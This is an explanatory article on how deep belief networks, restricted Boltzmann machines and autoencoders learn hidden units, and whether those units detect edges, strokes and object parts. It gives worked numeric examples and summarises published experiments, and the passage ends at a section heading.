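# What hidden units in deep belief networks detect: from edges to object parts

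## How deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders learn their hidden units

A deep belief network (DBN) is a neural network with several layers of hidden units that learns to model data one layer at a time. A hidden unit is a variable that the network computes from its input and that is not part of the data. If the data are photographs, the bottom layer holds the pixel values and every layer above it is hidden. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should stand for, and most of the training uses no labels such as "seven" or "face". A stacked autoencoder is a similar network whose layers each learn to encode their input and then reconstruct it. Interest in both grew quickly after *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) described a training method fast enough to be practical.

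The best-known claim about what these units detect comes from Lee, Grosse and colleagues at Stanford University. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), they trained a variant of the DBN on unlabelled images and wrote that its first three layers "learn edge detectors, object parts, and objects respectively". They kept the sentence in the 2011 journal version, *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*. Before either paper, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues had written in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that the upper layers of a DBN are "supposed to" represent more abstract concepts, while the lower ones extract low-level features.

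Whether a hidden unit can represent one edge or one nose depends on how the network computes the unit's value from an input and how training sets the weights used in that computation.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The building block of a DBN is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network of two layers. The visible units hold the data and the hidden units sit above them. Every visible unit has a connection to every hidden unit, the connection has the same strength in both directions, and units within a layer have no connections to each other. For images whose pixels are either 0 or 1, Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives each joint setting of the two layers an energy:

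E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is the state of pixel i and hⱼ is the state of hidden unit j, which is also 0 or 1. The weight between them is wᵢⱼ. The numbers aᵢ and bⱼ are biases, which make a unit more or less likely to be on whatever the other layer is doing. Low energy means high probability:

p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible settings of the visible and hidden units, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive weight lowers the energy when the pixel and hidden unit it connects are both on, which makes that combination more likely.

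Black-or-white pixels are a poor description of a photograph. For real-valued data Hinton gives each visible unit Gaussian noise instead, and recommends first rescaling the data so that every component has mean 0 and variance 1. With the noise variance also set to 1, the energy becomes:

E(v, h) = Σᵢ (vᵢ − aᵢ)²/2 − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

The squared term stops pixel values from growing without limit. Lee and colleagues use a version with the square multiplied out, which differs only by a constant.

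From the energy follow two conditional distributions, one for each direction. For binary units they are:

p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For real-valued pixels, the first formula stays the same and the second becomes a normal distribution with mean aᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ and variance 1. Hidden units have no connections to each other, so for a given image, each one's probability does not depend on the states of the others.

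A 2×2 patch of pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, is enough to illustrate the first formula. In this example, one hidden unit has a weight of −2 to each left pixel, a weight of +2 to each right pixel and a bias of −3.

| Patch | Total input | Probability that the unit turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Left dark, right bright | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0.73 |
| All bright | −3 − 4 + 4 = −3 | 0.05 |
| All dark | −3 | 0.05 |
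| Top dark, bottom bright | −3 − 2 + 2 = −3 | 0.05 |
| Left bright, right dark | −3 − 4 = −7 | 0.001 |

Four black-or-white pixels can form sixteen patches, and only the first in the table turns this unit on more often than not. The unit detects a vertical edge that runs from dark to light. Changing the brightness of all four pixels equally does not affect the unit, because its positive and negative weights cancel.

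### Learning the weights

Somebody chose those weights by hand. An RBM has to find its own, by changing them so that the training images become more probable. The exact rule for doing this is short:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model)

Δwᵢⱼ is the change in the weight, ε is the learning rate (a small number), and the angle brackets stand for averages. The first average is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when training images drive the hidden units. The second is how often they are on together when the RBM produces its own images.

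The trouble lies in the second average. To get a fair sample of it one has to update all the hidden units, then all the visible units, then the hidden units again, and carry on like this for a very long time. The procedure is called alternating Gibbs sampling. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, cuts it short. It starts from a training image, draws a 0 or 1 for each hidden unit from the first conditional distribution, and uses the second to produce a reconstruction of the image. The reconstruction then drives the hidden units once more. The update becomes:

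Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

where "recon" marks the average taken with the reconstruction in place of the image.

In one such step for the four-pixel unit, the pixel biases are zero, the input is the dark-to-light edge, and the random draw turns the unit on. The reconstruction gives each right pixel a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and each left pixel σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, which is a slightly blurred copy of the edge. Given this copy, the unit turns on with probability 0.51. Hinton advises using probabilities when computing the averages, so the product of pixel and hidden unit on the right side is 0.73 for the data and about 0.45 for the reconstruction, and each right weight rises by 0.28ε. On the left the products are 0 and 0.06, so each weight falls by 0.06ε. The step makes the unit slightly more likely to turn on for this edge, to which it was already tuned.

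Contrastive divergence is a crude approximation of the exact learning rule. Hinton reports a proof by Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman that it does not follow the gradient of any function, though it works well in many applications. For hidden units that will feed another layer, he thinks a single sampling step may not be a drawback, since it makes the units keep most of the information in the image. Neither rule contains a term for edges or any other feature a person could name. If edge detectors appear, it is because they help account for the pixels. Sometimes an added penalty that keeps each unit off for most inputs also helps produce them.

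### Stacking the layers

A single RBM has only one layer of hidden units. To build a DBN, one trains several RBMs in sequence:

1. Train an RBM on the images.
2. Freeze its weights, run every training image through it, and record the activations of its hidden units.
3. Use those activations as the data for a second RBM, whose hidden units form the next layer.
4. Repeat for as many layers as the network is to have.

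Researchers call this greedy layer-wise training because each layer learns as well as it can without regard to later layers. *Deep belief networks* (Hinton, 2009) explains why hidden activations should make good training data. An RBM's weights determine both how a hidden pattern turns into an image and how often each hidden pattern occurs. Stacking keeps the mapping from hidden patterns to images but uses the next RBM as a better model of how often each pattern occurs. The 2006 paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, adding a layer improves the model.

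The standard example is still the network in "A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets", which Hinton and colleagues trained on MNIST, a public dataset of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The 784 pixels connect to a first hidden layer of 500 units, which connects to a second layer of 500. The second layer connects to a top layer of 2,000 units, which also connects to 10 label units, one for each digit. The network has about 1.7 million weights. Training each layer took 30 passes through 44,000 images, which lasted a few hours on the hardware of the day.

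In this phase, only the top layer was trained with labels, so the two lower hidden layers learned from pixels alone. The network then misread 2.49% of the 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues spent about a week fine-tuning all the layers together, which reduced the error to 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for the best support vector machine, a rival method of the time. Fine-tuning lets the labels influence the lower layers indirectly, through the states of the top layer. Whether a network found its features without labels therefore depends on which phase of training the features come from.

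The network's design also included no information about which pixels were neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order would not have affected the learning algorithm. If a hidden unit in such a network develops strong weights clustered in one small region, the clustering is due to the statistics of the digits.

### Generating downward and recognising upward

A trained DBN runs in two directions, and it is easy to confuse them when talking about what a unit means.

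Running the network downward produces images. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* describes this process for the 2006 network. A user switches on a label, such as "3", and lets the top layers update each other until they settle. The settled pattern in the second hidden layer then sets the first hidden layer, which sets the pixels to form a handwritten 3. These pictures are good evidence of what the whole network has learned about digits but weak evidence about any single unit, because hundreds of units act together to make each picture.

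The network recognises an image in an upward pass. The image's pixels determine the probability of each unit in the first hidden layer, and those units do the same for the next layer. A unit detects an edge if, in this pass, it takes a high value when the image contains the edge and a low value when it does not. The four-pixel table lists upward passes, while the reconstruction in the learning step was a downward pass.

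The upward formula gives exact probabilities in a single RBM but only an approximation in a stack, because of an effect called explaining away. Hinton's *Learning multiple layers of representation* illustrates this with a house that suddenly jumps. A truck may have hit it, or there may have been an earthquake. These causes are rare and unrelated, but once we know the house jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes a truck very unlikely. Similarly, when two hidden units could each account for the same patch of ink, one being on should make the other less likely to be on. The upward pass computes each unit as if the others in its layer were absent, so it can turn on a unit for an image that the full model would explain by other means.

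During greedy training, the upward and downward weights are the same. Fine-tuning the digit network unties them, so each unit in the lower layers then has one set of weights for recognising and another for generating. A picture of the generating weights shows what the unit generates, which may differ slightly from what it responds to. Lee and colleagues avoid this split by keeping two-way connections between all their layers, but a unit's value can then depend on the layer above it as well as on the image.

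### Autoencoders as building blocks

The greedy recipe does not need RBMs. An autoencoder can take their place, and its mathematics is simpler because it involves no probabilities over hidden states. In the notation of Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the input x into a hidden code y, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction z:

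y = σ(Wx + b)

z = σ(W′y + b′)

W and W′ are matrices of weights, b and b′ are vectors of biases, and σ acts on each component separately. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make z as close to x as possible, measured by squared error or cross-entropy. For real-valued data, the decoder usually leaves out the final σ. Many designs make W′ the transpose of W, so the same weights are used in both directions, as in an RBM.

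An autoencoder's encoder uses the same formula as an RBM's upward pass. An RBM treats the result as a probability and samples a 0 or 1 from it, while an autoencoder uses the number itself. Even this difference matters less in practice, because people who stack RBMs into a deep network usually pass the probabilities to the next layer. Findings about how to interpret the hidden units of one kind of network therefore apply to the other more easily than their different theories would suggest.

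Bengio and colleagues pretrained digit classifiers with three hidden layers, using either restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) or autoencoders, and then fine-tuned them with labels. The test error was 1.2% with RBMs and 1.4% with autoencoders, compared with 2.4% for a deep network that started from random weights.

If an ordinary autoencoder's hidden layer is at least as large as its input, the network can reconstruct the input almost perfectly by copying it, and its hidden units then detect nothing of interest. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a hidden layer smaller than the input. This forces compression, but it does not make individual units meaningful. Vincent and colleagues note that with linear units and squared error, a bottleneck recovers the same subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. However, the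 individual units need not line up with those directions. One could mix the units together in many ways, adjust the decoder to match, and reconstruct the images equally well. The layer as a whole carries the information in such a network, so there is no basis for assigning a separate meaning to any particular unit.

Sparse autoencoders take another approach to the copying problem. They may have more hidden units than inputs, but training keeps most of these units at or near zero for any given input. Vincent and colleagues argue that such codes should be easier to interpret than dense compressed codes, in which changing one aspect of the input tends to change every unit. Hinton likewise notes that RBM units that are rarely active are typically easier to interpret than units that are active half the time.

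The denoising autoencoder makes the task harder without changing the hidden layer. It damages the input before encoding it, for instance by setting a random fraction of the pixels to zero, and is trained to reconstruct the undamaged original. Copying the input no longer works, because missing pixels can only be filled in from the others, so the hidden units have to learn regularities that link pixels to one another. Inputs are damaged only during training. Once a layer is trained, it encodes clean inputs, and the results become the data for the next layer, as in ordinary stacking.

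### Feature detectors and receptive fields

The habit of asking what a single unit detects comes from neuroscience. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed spots, bars and edges of light to cats, and later to monkeys, while recording the electrical activity of single cells in the visual cortex. Many cells in area V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, fired when an edge or bar appeared at a particular place and angle. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field where light affects the cell. In the cells that Hubel and Wiesel named simple cells, this field has zones where light excites the cell and zones where light inhibits it. Adding up the light in the excitatory zones and subtracting the light in the inhibitory zones roughly predicts the cell's response.

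The four-pixel unit resembles a simple cell, with an excitatory zone on the right and an inhibitory zone on the left. A physiologist has to map a cell's zones by trial and error, but an RBM's can be read directly from its weights. Hinton recommends displaying each hidden unit's weights as an image, and he calls these images "receptive" fields (the quotation marks are his). His 2007 review also cites single-cell recordings as a sign that the brain has a hierarchy of progressively more complex features, and a network whose layers progress from edges to objects would fit that picture well. This resemblance helps explain why the claim caught on, but it is not evidence that the upper layers of any particular network behave this way.

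Hinton writes that the latent variables of a DBN are "often called hidden units or feature detectors", as if the two names meant the same. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, 2010) defines features as properties or attributes that can be computed from the input. By this definition, every hidden unit, even one with random weights, detects a feature. The claim that hidden units detect edges and object parts is much stronger. It requires a unit to turn on for a kind of input that people recognise as one thing and stay off for other inputs.

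Even for a first-layer unit, the weights do not fully determine what the unit detects. Lee and colleagues write that a hidden unit is on with high probability whenever the input matches its weights, but how close the match has to be depends on the bias, which a picture of the weights leaves out. If the bias of the four-pixel unit rises from −3 to −1, the picture stays the same, but the full edge now turns the unit on with probability 0.95. Four other patches, such as one with a single bright pixel on the right, now turn it on with probability 0.73, the same as the full edge did before the change.

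The weights of units in higher layers can't be viewed directly as images. A unit in the second hidden layer of the digit network, for example, has 500 weights from the layer below and none from the pixels. To show what it detects, researchers have to choose a method for translating those weights into an image, and different methods can give different images.

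## What the first-layer weights look like: edges and strokes

Units in the first hidden layer are easy to interpret because their weights connect directly to the pixels. A unit's total input is linear in the pixels, so each pixel contributes its value times its weight, regardless of the other pixels. The logistic function is increasing, so the image with the largest total input also gives the highest probability that the unit turns on. Doubling the contrast of a good image doubles its weighted sum, so there is a best image only if we fix the image's size, defined as the square root of the summed squares of its pixel values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum is then at most the size of the weights times the size of the image, and an image reaches this limit only if it is proportional to the weights. The best image is therefore the unit's own weights, scaled to the fixed size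 and arranged as a picture. This picture is called the unit's filter.

The four-pixel edge detector has weights of −2 on both left pixels and +2 on both right pixels, so its weights have size 4. The largest weighted sum an image of size 1 can give is 4, and the image that gives it has −½ in both left pixels and ½ in both right pixels.

A unit can also turn on for images that look quite unlike its filter, because adding any pattern with a weighted sum of zero does not affect the unit.

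Preprocessing makes the weights harder to interpret as pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and many studies first whiten their images with a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels and equalises their variance. If M is the whitening matrix and w holds a unit's weights to the whitened data, the unit's filter on the original pixels is Mᵀw. The image that whitening turns into w is a different picture, M⁻¹w, called a basis function. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, drew both for the same units. The filters were small and local, while the basis functions spread across the whole patch and looked like edges in a photograph. Two studies of similar units can therefore print different-looking pictures if one shows filters and the other shows basis functions.

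### Drawing a second-layer unit as a weighted sum

The simplest way to draw a second-layer unit is to multiply each first-layer filter by its weight to the unit and add up the results.

First-layer unit A is the four-pixel detector for a left-dark, right-bright edge, with its bias of −3. First-layer unit B is the same detector turned by 90 degrees, so it detects a dark top and a bright bottom. A second-layer unit has a weight of 6 to each and a bias of −4. In its weighted-sum picture, the top left pixel is −24, the bottom right pixel is 24 and the other two are 0, so the unit looks like a detector for a bright bottom-right corner. The table compares the picture's weighted sum for four patches with what the network computes.

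| Patch | Sum from the picture | Unit A | Unit B | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bottom right bright | 24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Left dark, right bright | 24 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Top dark, bottom bright | 24 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All dark | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The unit responds more strongly to either edge than to the corner, although the picture suggests equal responses. This is because, after the first layer's logistic function, one strong match adds more to the unit's input than two moderate ones. Raising the first-layer biases to −1 and lowering the second-layer bias to −8 reverses the order, with an output of 0.68 for the corner and 0.34 for each edge. The picture stays the same because it includes neither the biases nor the logistic function.

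Negative weights cause another problem. If the second-layer unit had a weight of −6 to unit A, the picture would include A's filter with dark and bright swapped, as though the opposite edge activated the second-layer unit. But the opposite edge can only switch A off, and A is already almost off for a blank patch, so at most this removes a little inhibition.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007), drew 200 second-layer units this way and showed the most strongly connected first-layer filters beside each one. In another figure, they added up only the three strongest filters. Leaving out the rest is risky if many weak connections act together, since a hundred weights of 0.05 can add up to 5, more than three weights of 1. In their network, though, most second-layer weights were very small, only a few were large, and few first-layer units were on at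 any time, so the omission probably mattered less.

Lee and colleagues' pictures showed edges lined up end to end, and edges meeting at corners and junctions. The group also measured how the units responded to drawn angles. Researchers soon developed other ways to picture higher units, and *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compared several of them.

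### A penalty that keeps units mostly off

The first layer of the 2007 network is a sparse RBM. Ordinary RBMs tend to spread each image over many active units. Earlier algorithms that produced edge filters had kept most of their units quiet, so Lee and colleagues added a penalty to make the RBM do the same. Training minimises:

−Σₗ log P(v⁽ˡ⁾) + λ Σⱼ (p − qⱼ)²

The first term is the usual RBM objective, which makes the training images v⁽ˡ⁾ more probable. In the second, qⱼ is the average probability that hidden unit j is on across the training set, p is a low target for that average, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each round of training has two steps:

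1. Update the weights and biases by contrastive divergence.
2. Take a gradient step that reduces the penalty.

The second step changes only the hidden biases. Lee and colleagues estimated the averages from small batches of images, which skews the gradient, and they chose to adjust only the numbers that directly control how often a unit is on. Lee later gave a simpler version of the step that led to qualitatively the same results:

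Δbⱼ ∝ p − qⱼ

If the target probability is 0.02 and a unit has been on with an average probability of 0.10, its bias falls in proportion to the difference, 0.08. If the unit's average is below the target, its bias rises.

The penalty applies to a unit's average activation over images, so a unit that turned on with probability 0.02 for every image would satisfy it and detect nothing. The first term prevents this, because such a unit doesn't help explain the images. To be useful while on 2% of the time, a unit has to turn on only for inputs it matches well. The penalty doesn't update the weights, so any edges in them come from contrastive divergence, which runs with biases that keep the units mostly off.

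For natural images, Lee and colleagues used 100,000 patches of 14×14 pixels, sampled at random from 2,000 photographs. The network had 196 visible units, 400 hidden units and a target activation of p = 0.02, so on average about eight hidden units were on for each patch. The learned filters were Gabor-like, meaning small, oriented, striped patterns that each respond to an edge at one place and angle. Lee and colleagues judged this by eye, but the paper prints all 400 filters, so readers can check that the examples weren't hand-picked.

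Lee and colleagues also trained a sparse RBM with 200 hidden units on the MNIST digits, after whitening had reduced each image from 784 pixels to 69 numbers. Many of the units, though not all, roughly represented pen strokes. To draw the units, they reversed the whitening, so the pictures show M⁻¹w. They found similar results without whitening.

The same learning rule thus produced edges from photographs and strokes from digits, so the difference must come from the data.

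### Removing the penalty, or adding noise

The evidence on whether the sparsity penalty is responsible for the edges depends on the network. The 2009 convolutional DBN applies each filter at every position in the image. Its first layer had 24 filters of 10×10 pixels, which became oriented, local edge detectors when trained on natural scenes. When Lee and colleagues removed the penalty, the algorithm failed to learn oriented edges. They report this in one sentence and do not describe the filters it learned instead.

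This network would need the penalty because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a network with many more hidden units than pixels can learn trivial solutions, such as detectors for single pixels. Each filter produces a map of hidden units about as large as the image, so 24 filters give the hidden layer roughly 24 times as many units as there are pixels.

The result was less clear-cut for the 2007 network, which had only about twice as many hidden units as pixels. Most other researchers who had trained ordinary RBMs on natural patches seemed to get diffuse filters that did not represent edges. Lee and colleagues sometimes got edge filters from an ordinary RBM, but this took long training and depended on the settings, and a second layer still learned few corners. The sparsity penalty therefore makes edges much more reliable in a small RBM but is not strictly necessary.

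Autoencoders provide a cleaner comparison. Vincent and colleagues trained single autoencoders on 12×12 patches of whitened natural scenes and varied the method used to keep each one from copying its input.

| Training | Hidden units | Filters learned |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, bottleneck | 50 | Local blobs |
| No noise | 200 | No recognisable structure |
| No noise, penalty on large weights | 200 | Some local blobs |
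| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 200 | Gabor-like edge detectors |
| Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels | 100 | Gabor-like, slightly less local |
| 55% of pixels set to zero | 100 | Edge detectors and striped gratings |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully dark or fully bright. Vincent and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, a standard way to restrain a network, but none of the ten penalty strengths they tested, from 0.0001 to 1, produced Gabor-like filters. Too little Gaussian noise also failed to produce them, and the resulting filters were like those of an ordinary autoencoder.

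The patches were whitened in every row of the table, so whitening alone was not enough to produce edges in these autoencoders. The denoising autoencoders learned edges without an explicit sparsity penalty, so that penalty was not necessary. The kind of noise also mattered, since zeroing out more than half of the pixels produced gratings, which extend across much more of the patch than an edge does. So what a first-layer unit detects depends on the training task as well as the images.

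On digits, the amount of noise changed the scale of the filters. Vincent and colleagues started several autoencoders from the same random weights, which let them follow individual units across networks, and set a different fraction of the pixels to zero when training each one. With no noise, most filters looked random and a few detected small blobs of ink. With more noise, many more filters had a clear structure, including strokes and parts of digits such as loops. A unit that detected a blob at low noise often detected a stroke at higher noise, in about the same position and at about the same angle.

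This makes sense because the network can guess a single missing pixel from the ones next to it, but when half the pixels are missing, it has to use evidence from further away. This result also means that a one-layer network can learn digit parts, so bigger and more complex features do not always require more layers.

### Edges without a deep belief network

Much simpler algorithms, some of them a decade older, find the same edge filters as the first layer of a DBN. The filters are therefore weak evidence that a DBN has begun to see as the brain does, though people sometimes treat them as a sign of this.

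In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions. Their method, sparse coding, looks for basis functions that reconstruct the patches accurately while keeping most of the coefficients in each sum close to zero. It minimises:

Σ (image − reconstruction)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over pixels, aᵢ is the coefficient of basis function i, σ is a scaling constant, and S is a function such as log(1 + x²) that penalizes activity spread over many coefficients more than the same total activity concentrated in a few. The model has a single layer and uses no labels. When it was trained on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, nearly all of its 192 basis functions became local and oriented, each tuned to a particular scale.

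The features an algorithm learns under a sparsity constraint depend on the images it is trained on. Olshausen and Field showed this with artificial images. The algorithm learned single pixels when they built each image from a few randomly chosen pixels, gratings when they used a few gratings, and Gabor patterns when they used a few Gabor patterns. Sparsity leads the algorithm to parts that can be combined a few at a time to form each image, and for photographs those parts look like edges.

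Olshausen and Field also ran principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. The resulting patterns spread across the whole patch. The first few looked oriented, but edges were not the cause, since noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural images but randomised phases produced patterns that looked identical. Randomising the phases destroys edges because an edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, and the phases determine where that happens. A weight picture can therefore show angled stripes even when the training images contain no edges, so it is worth checking what the same algorithm learns from noise before interpreting the stripes.

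Bell and Sejnowski reached the same conclusion about pairwise correlations using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. From 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels, ICA learned 144 filters, most of them local and oriented. Principal component analysis again gave global patterns. Whitening alone gave a single pixel-wide spot with a surround of the opposite sign, repeated at every position. All three methods remove pairwise correlations, so those correlations cannot explain why only ICA produced edge filters. ICA also uses higher-order statistics, which include the alignment of phases.

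Independence and sparsity are closely related here. A common measure of sparsity is kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally very large, and 0 for a normal distribution. The average kurtosis was 10.0 for the outputs of the ICA filters, compared with 4.5 for whitening and 3.7 for principal components. Bell and Sejnowski did not penalise activity directly, but their version of ICA assumes that the independent components are sparse, so their result is more closely related to sparse coding than it first appears.

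ICA learned qualitatively similar filters with or without whitening, though training was much slower without it, but K-means needed whitening to learn edge filters. K-means is a clustering algorithm that assigns each patch to the nearest of K centroids and then moves each centroid to the average of its patches. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) ran it on patches from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. On whitened patches, the centroids became sharply local edge filters, very similar to those that sparse RBMs and sparse autoencoders learned from the same images. K-means did not learn such filters from raw patches, whereas the RBMs and autoencoders still learned Gabor-like filters, though less distinct ones.

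Whitening probably helps because the strongest regularity in a photograph is that neighbouring pixels are similar. K-means compares patches by their pixel-by-pixel distance, and broad differences in brightness dominate that distance until whitening removes them. K-means also imposes a strict form of sparsity, since it assigns each patch to exactly one cluster.

Two of the three people who built the sparse RBM, Lee and Ng, took part in this comparison, and their RBM did not come out ahead. Coates and colleagues used each algorithm's features to train a classifier and measured its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images:

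| Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means, nearest centroid only | 68.6% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, graded response | 77.9% |
| K-means, graded response, 4,000 features | 79.6% |

All rows but the last used 1,600 features. K-means with enough features also beat a two-layer convolutional DBN from another study, which had reached 78.9%.

The first and fourth rows both use centroids that K-means learned in the same way, so pictures of the centroids would look alike and would not show that the units respond differently. In one case, the nearest centroid gives a 1 and all others give 0. In the other, each centroid's response is the amount by which its distance to the patch falls below the average distance, or 0 if it does not. Changing from the 1-or-0 response to the distance-based one added 9.3 percentage points.

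Edge filters are good evidence that an algorithm has learned real structure in photographs beyond pairwise correlations, but they hardly distinguish a DBN from competing algorithms. Lee and colleagues wrote that their results by no means indicate that the cortex is a sparse RBM, and may instead suggest that contours, corners and junctions are fundamental to the statistics of natural images.

The case for DBNs depends on what happens when layers are stacked. Lee had found it difficult to stack sparse coding layers into a hierarchy, and suggested two reasons. Sparse coding is meant for input that is not sparse, but the second layer would receive the sparse output of the first. It also requires solving an optimisation problem to compute the coefficients for each image, whereas an RBM needs only one upward pass.

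## Object parts in convolutional deep belief networks

RBMs are easy to stack, but an ordinary RBM does not scale well to a whole photograph. Each hidden unit has a weight to every pixel, or 40,000 weights for a 200×200 image, and the network has to learn an edge in the top left corner separately from the same edge in the bottom right. Lee and colleagues designed the convolutional DBN to avoid this duplication. Their 2009 experiments are the main evidence that layers progress from edges to object parts to objects. The layer that learned edges was trained on different images from the layers that learned parts.

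### One filter for all positions

The hidden units of a convolutional RBM form groups. All the units in a group have the same weights and the same bias, but each unit applies them to a different small window of the image. If group k has the filter Wₖ and the bias bₖ, its unit at row i and column j turns on with probability:

P(hₖ(i, j) = 1 | v) = σ(bₖ + Σᵣₛ Wₖ(r, s) v(i + r − 1, j + s − 1))

The sum runs over the rows r and columns s of the filter. This is the upward formula of an ordinary RBM, restricted to the window whose top left pixel is at (i, j).

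A group has one unit for each position at which its filter fits inside the image. On a 200×200 image, a 10×10 filter fits in 191 × 191 = 36,481 positions, so 24 filters give about 876,000 hidden units. These units share only 2,400 weights. An ordinary RBM with as many hidden units would need about 35 billion weights.

Lee and colleagues count each group of hidden units that share a filter as one feature. A single hidden unit detects something narrower, such as a vertical edge at one position. If a group's filter matches vertical edges, the group has a detector for them at every position in the image. The network's ability to find a pattern at any position therefore comes from its design and is not evidence of what it has learned.

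### Probabilistic max-pooling

To detect larger things, units in higher layers have to draw on larger areas of the image. Convolutional networks usually achieve this by following each layer of detection units with a layer of pooling units, each of which takes the maximum over a small block of detection units. Pooling shrinks the map, so a filter of the same size covers more of the image in the next layer. It also makes the next layer less sensitive to small shifts.

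Taking a maximum works only in the upward direction, because a pooling unit's value of 1 does not determine which detection units below it should be on. A generative model needs that information to run downward. Lee and colleagues therefore made pooling probabilistic. They divided each group of detection units into C×C blocks, with C equal to 2 or 3, and connected each block to one pooling unit. At most one detection unit in a block can be on, and the pooling unit is on exactly when one of them is.

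A 2×2 block then has five possible states instead of sixteen, one for each detection unit being on and one for all of them being off. If Iⱼ is the input to detection unit j, meaning its bias plus the weighted sum of its window, then:

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = e^(Iⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ e^(Iₘ))

P(p = 0 | v) = 1 / (1 + Σₘ e^(Iₘ))

Here p is the pooling unit and the sums run over the units in the block. The 1 in the denominator is the term for the state in which every unit is off. For a block with a single unit, the first formula reduces to σ(Iⱼ), as in an ordinary RBM.

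The table shows the calculation for a block whose four units receive the inputs 2, 0, 0 and −1. The denominator is 1 + 7.39 + 1 + 1 + 0.37 = 10.76.

| State | Input | Probability in the block | Probability if the units were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit on | 2 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Second unit on | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Third unit on | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Fourth unit on | −1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
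| All units off | – | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The pooling unit is on with probability 0.91. If the image shifts so that the first two units swap inputs, that probability stays the same because the formula does not depend on the order of the inputs. A larger shift moves the strong input into a neighbouring block and turns on a different pooling unit, so one layer of pooling only keeps the output the same for shifts of a pixel or two.

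Units in a block also compete. The second unit would have a 0.5 probability of being on by itself, but the first unit's strong input cuts this to 0.09. If the first unit's input fell to −1, the second unit's probability would rise to 0.27 with no change in its own input. A detection unit may therefore stay off even when its filter matches its window well, because a neighbour matches better.

Lee and colleagues found that in a three-layer network with 200×200 input images, computing the hidden units took about 10 times as long without pooling and more than 100 times as long without shared weights.

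### Contours and corners from natural scenes

In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two layers on the Kyoto dataset of natural scene photographs. The first layer's 24 edge filters were 10×10 pixels. The second layer had 100 filters, also 10×10, connected to pooling units instead of pixels. With a pooling ratio of C = 2, ten pooling units in a row span 20 positions of a first-layer filter, so each second-layer unit draws on a window of 29×29 pixels. In the 2011 version, Lee and colleagues report sparsity penalty targets of 0.003 for activations in the first layer and 0.005 in the second, much lower than the 0.02 in their 2007 network.

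Many of the second-layer filters responded selectively to contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries. Lee and colleagues do not report how many did, or give measured responses for this layer. They drew the filters as weighted sums of first-layer filters, so the pictures have the drawbacks of that method.

None of these features is an object part, but they are useful for recognising objects. Lee and colleagues ran the network on images from Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 object categories, and trained a support vector machine on the activations. With 15 labelled images per category, accuracy was 53.2% using the first layer and 57.7% using both layers. With 30 images per category, adding the second layer raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.4%, close to the 66.2% of the best comparable method in their table. The second layer therefore adds information about objects, although its training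 images were unrelated to the test. The gain doesn't show that any single unit has a clear meaning, because the classifier combines all the features, and using both layers gives it more of them.

Lee and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on the MNIST digits, with 40 filters in each layer. The first layer learned strokes, and the second combined them into larger parts of digits. Each second-layer unit covers a 23×23-pixel window of the 28×28 image, which is large enough to contain most of a digit. A classifier trained on both layers misclassified 0.82% of the test digits, compared with 1.25% for the fine-tuned DBN of 2006.

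### Parts from images of a single category

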